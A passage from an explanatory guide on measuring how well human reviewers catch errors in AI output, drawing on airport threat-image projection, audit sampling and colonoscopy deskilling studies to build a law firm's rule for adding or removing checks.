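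The two invented reviewers also show how override rates can mislead. If only 2% of the tool's real output is wrong, and both reviewers work as they did in the test, A will override about 7% of the output and B about 16%. A manager who took overrides as a sign of care would prefer B.

The ICO's *Human review* recommends logging each override and the reason for it. The reasons help separate corrections from changes of style, but the log doesn't record the errors that reviewers accepted.

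### How tests differ from real work

Many study participants are not professionals. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and all three trials of AI in legal work used law students. Students may overlook a holding that would surprise an experienced lawyer, but they also don't have clients interrupting them. A firm that tests a check on students should have a few practising lawyers review the same outputs, and should treat the results cautiously if the two groups miss different errors.

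Tests also contain more errors than live work. The error rate is 20% in the two-reviewer example and was 22% in the physicians' drafts. People are less likely to find rare things, so a reviewer who catches 55% of errors in such a test may catch fewer when only 2% of outputs are wrong. But at a 2% error rate, the firm would need 2,000 outputs to include 40 errors. It could use a high error rate to compare two screen designs, then measure the actual catch rate in live work.

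People who know they are being tested may try harder, or may take less care because nothing real depends on the result. Anthropic's testers knew the company was evaluating them and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A firm can hide the purpose of a short test, but it should get consent in advance and explain the purpose afterwards.

### Seeded errors in live work

Airport screening has the longest record of seeding errors during real work. *Threat Image Projection*, from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes the method as a daily test that the agency uses to evaluate officers and plan their training. The software typically adds a fake weapon or bomb to 1–4% of bag images. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it.

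In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many tests it takes to compare screeners. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. For decisions that affect someone's job, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. To reach 0.9, the airport needed 357 tests per person in the first six months but 728 in the last six. By then most screeners found nearly all the fake threats, so their scores hardly differed. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

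The scores did predict how well screeners found real prohibited items. Auditors tried to smuggle such items through the checkpoint in 1,184 covert tests, and screeners with higher scores caught more of them. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that someone who scores 90% would detect 90% of real threats.

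A law firm could adapt the method by planting mistakes that its own tool has made before. It might remove a condition from a holding in one draft and delete the controlling case from the search results in another. The firm needs both kinds because reviewers may find omissions especially hard to notice, a problem also reported in *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes.

The firm also has to keep seeded errors from reaching a court. Software should list them, reveal each one as soon as the reviewer decides, restore the original text, and block filing until every seeded error is gone. The reviewer then has to check the restored text. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they know it contains no projected threat.

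Suppose the firm seeds errors in 3% of citations and each reviewer checks 100 citations a week. One reviewer will see three seeded errors a week and need about 33 weeks to see 100, while ten reviewers together will see 100 in just over three weeks. The firm can find out fairly quickly whether the check works, but it should wait longer before judging individual reviewers. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a law firm that did this might encourage reviewers to look for seeded errors instead of reading the brief.

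Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. The catch rate could therefore fall if the firm stops seeding.

### Audits of accepted output

An audit can find errors that nobody planted. Suppose a law firm's reviewers examine 1,100 AI statements in a month, accept 1,000 and reject 100. A second lawyer rechecks all 100 rejected statements and a random 150 of the accepted ones, shuffled together so that she doesn't know what the first reviewer decided.

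She agrees that 60 of the rejected statements were wrong. She also finds three errors among the 150 accepted ones, or 2%, which suggests about 20 errors among all 1,000. The estimates are then

catch rate = 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

false alarm rate = 40 / (40 + 980) ≈ 4%

Three errors are a weak basis for an estimate. The number of missed errors could plausibly be from 7 to 57, which would put the catch rate between 51% and 90%. The auditor can also miss the same errors as the first reviewer, particularly omissions, so she should run her own search on at least some of the questions.

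*Human review* advises organisations to set the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable margin of error in a written plan. A firm that chooses its limit after seeing the results may be tempted to pick one it has already met.

### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the system tested. Zhu and Cai argue that an AI system's performance depends on the model, the software around it, the setting, and the person or institution that delegates the work. They cite a coding agent whose results depended heavily on the commands and feedback in its interface. A legal research tool may therefore need a new test when the vendor changes the search database or the screen, even if the model stays the same.

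The easiest retest is to run a fixed set of questions with known answers through the new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the firm needs about 430 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The firm should keep the questions private so that the vendor can't tune the tool to them. Running a smaller set every week could reveal a change that the vendor didn't announce.

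The new version may make errors that are harder to spot, so the firm also has to repeat the test with reviewers. Until then, it shouldn't use old results to justify a lighter check.

### Attention over an hour, skill over months

A check that works at the start of a session may not work an hour later. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research, reports that when people watch for something that rarely appears, their performance often drops within 30 minutes, or within five to ten if the task is very demanding. In one study of airport screeners, performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

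At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Reading opinions is more varied than screening bags, so a lawyer may stay alert for longer, but a firm should not assume so. It can check by spreading seeded errors evenly over a session and comparing the share she catches early with the share she catches late.

Skill may decline over months if people stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for procedures without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

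The drop was probably more than chance, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers did not assign AI at random. After AI became available, the patients who had a colonoscopy without it may have differed from earlier patients, and the season had also changed. A later comment, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also urges caution.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

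| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in either group between the periods before and after they used AI. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they didn't clearly keep the gain. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

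The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. The Polish data are consistent with a fall of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range for finding a polyp is from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. There may also have been no loss of skill, and neither study followed doctors through years of daily use.

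A law firm can test whether its lawyers are losing skill by occasionally giving them research questions to answer without AI and comparing their scores over time. Detecting a six-point drop in Poland took more than 1,400 procedures, so a small firm would notice only a much larger drop.

### A rule for adding, moving and removing checks

These measurements supply the estimates for the cost test of whether a check pays. A firm can turn that test into a rule:

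- **Add** a check when a law or court requires it, or when it pays according to the results of a pilot. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, add the check first and measure it afterwards.
- **Move** a check earlier when most of the errors it catches arose at an earlier step and a trial there saves more time than it costs. Keep a late check on anything that can still change.
- **Redesign** a check when d′ is near zero or the catch rate is too low for the check to pay. The firm can change the display, the reviewer or the workload, and then test again.
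- **Remove** a check only when nothing requires it and it would not pay even at the top of the 95% intervals for the error rate and the catch rate. Keep auditing a sample, and restore the check if errors exceed the limit set in advance or the tool changes.

Removing a check takes stronger evidence than adding one because an escaped error usually costs more than some unnecessary checking. To apply the rule, the firm needs the following data for each check:

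- the tool's error rate for that task and version
- the catch rate and false alarm rate, with their intervals
- the time the check takes
- the cost of an escaped error and of a false alarm
- the step at which each error arose

Suppose reviewers A and B check the holdings in our lawyer's brief. As in the earlier example, 8% of the holdings are wrong, an escaped error costs $5,000, each reading costs $67 and each false alarm costs $250. A's check prevents an average loss of $220 per holding and costs $81, including false alarms. Even at a catch rate of 40%, the low end of A's interval, the check would prevent a loss of $160 per holding, which is still more than it costs, so the firm should keep it.

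B's check costs $104 and prevents only $60 in losses. At the top of B's interval, 29%, it would prevent $116, so the firm doesn't have enough evidence to remove the check, and it couldn't do so for a court filing anyway. The firm should find out why B misses so much, perhaps in a think-aloud session, and have A check the holdings until B does better on a new set of outputs.
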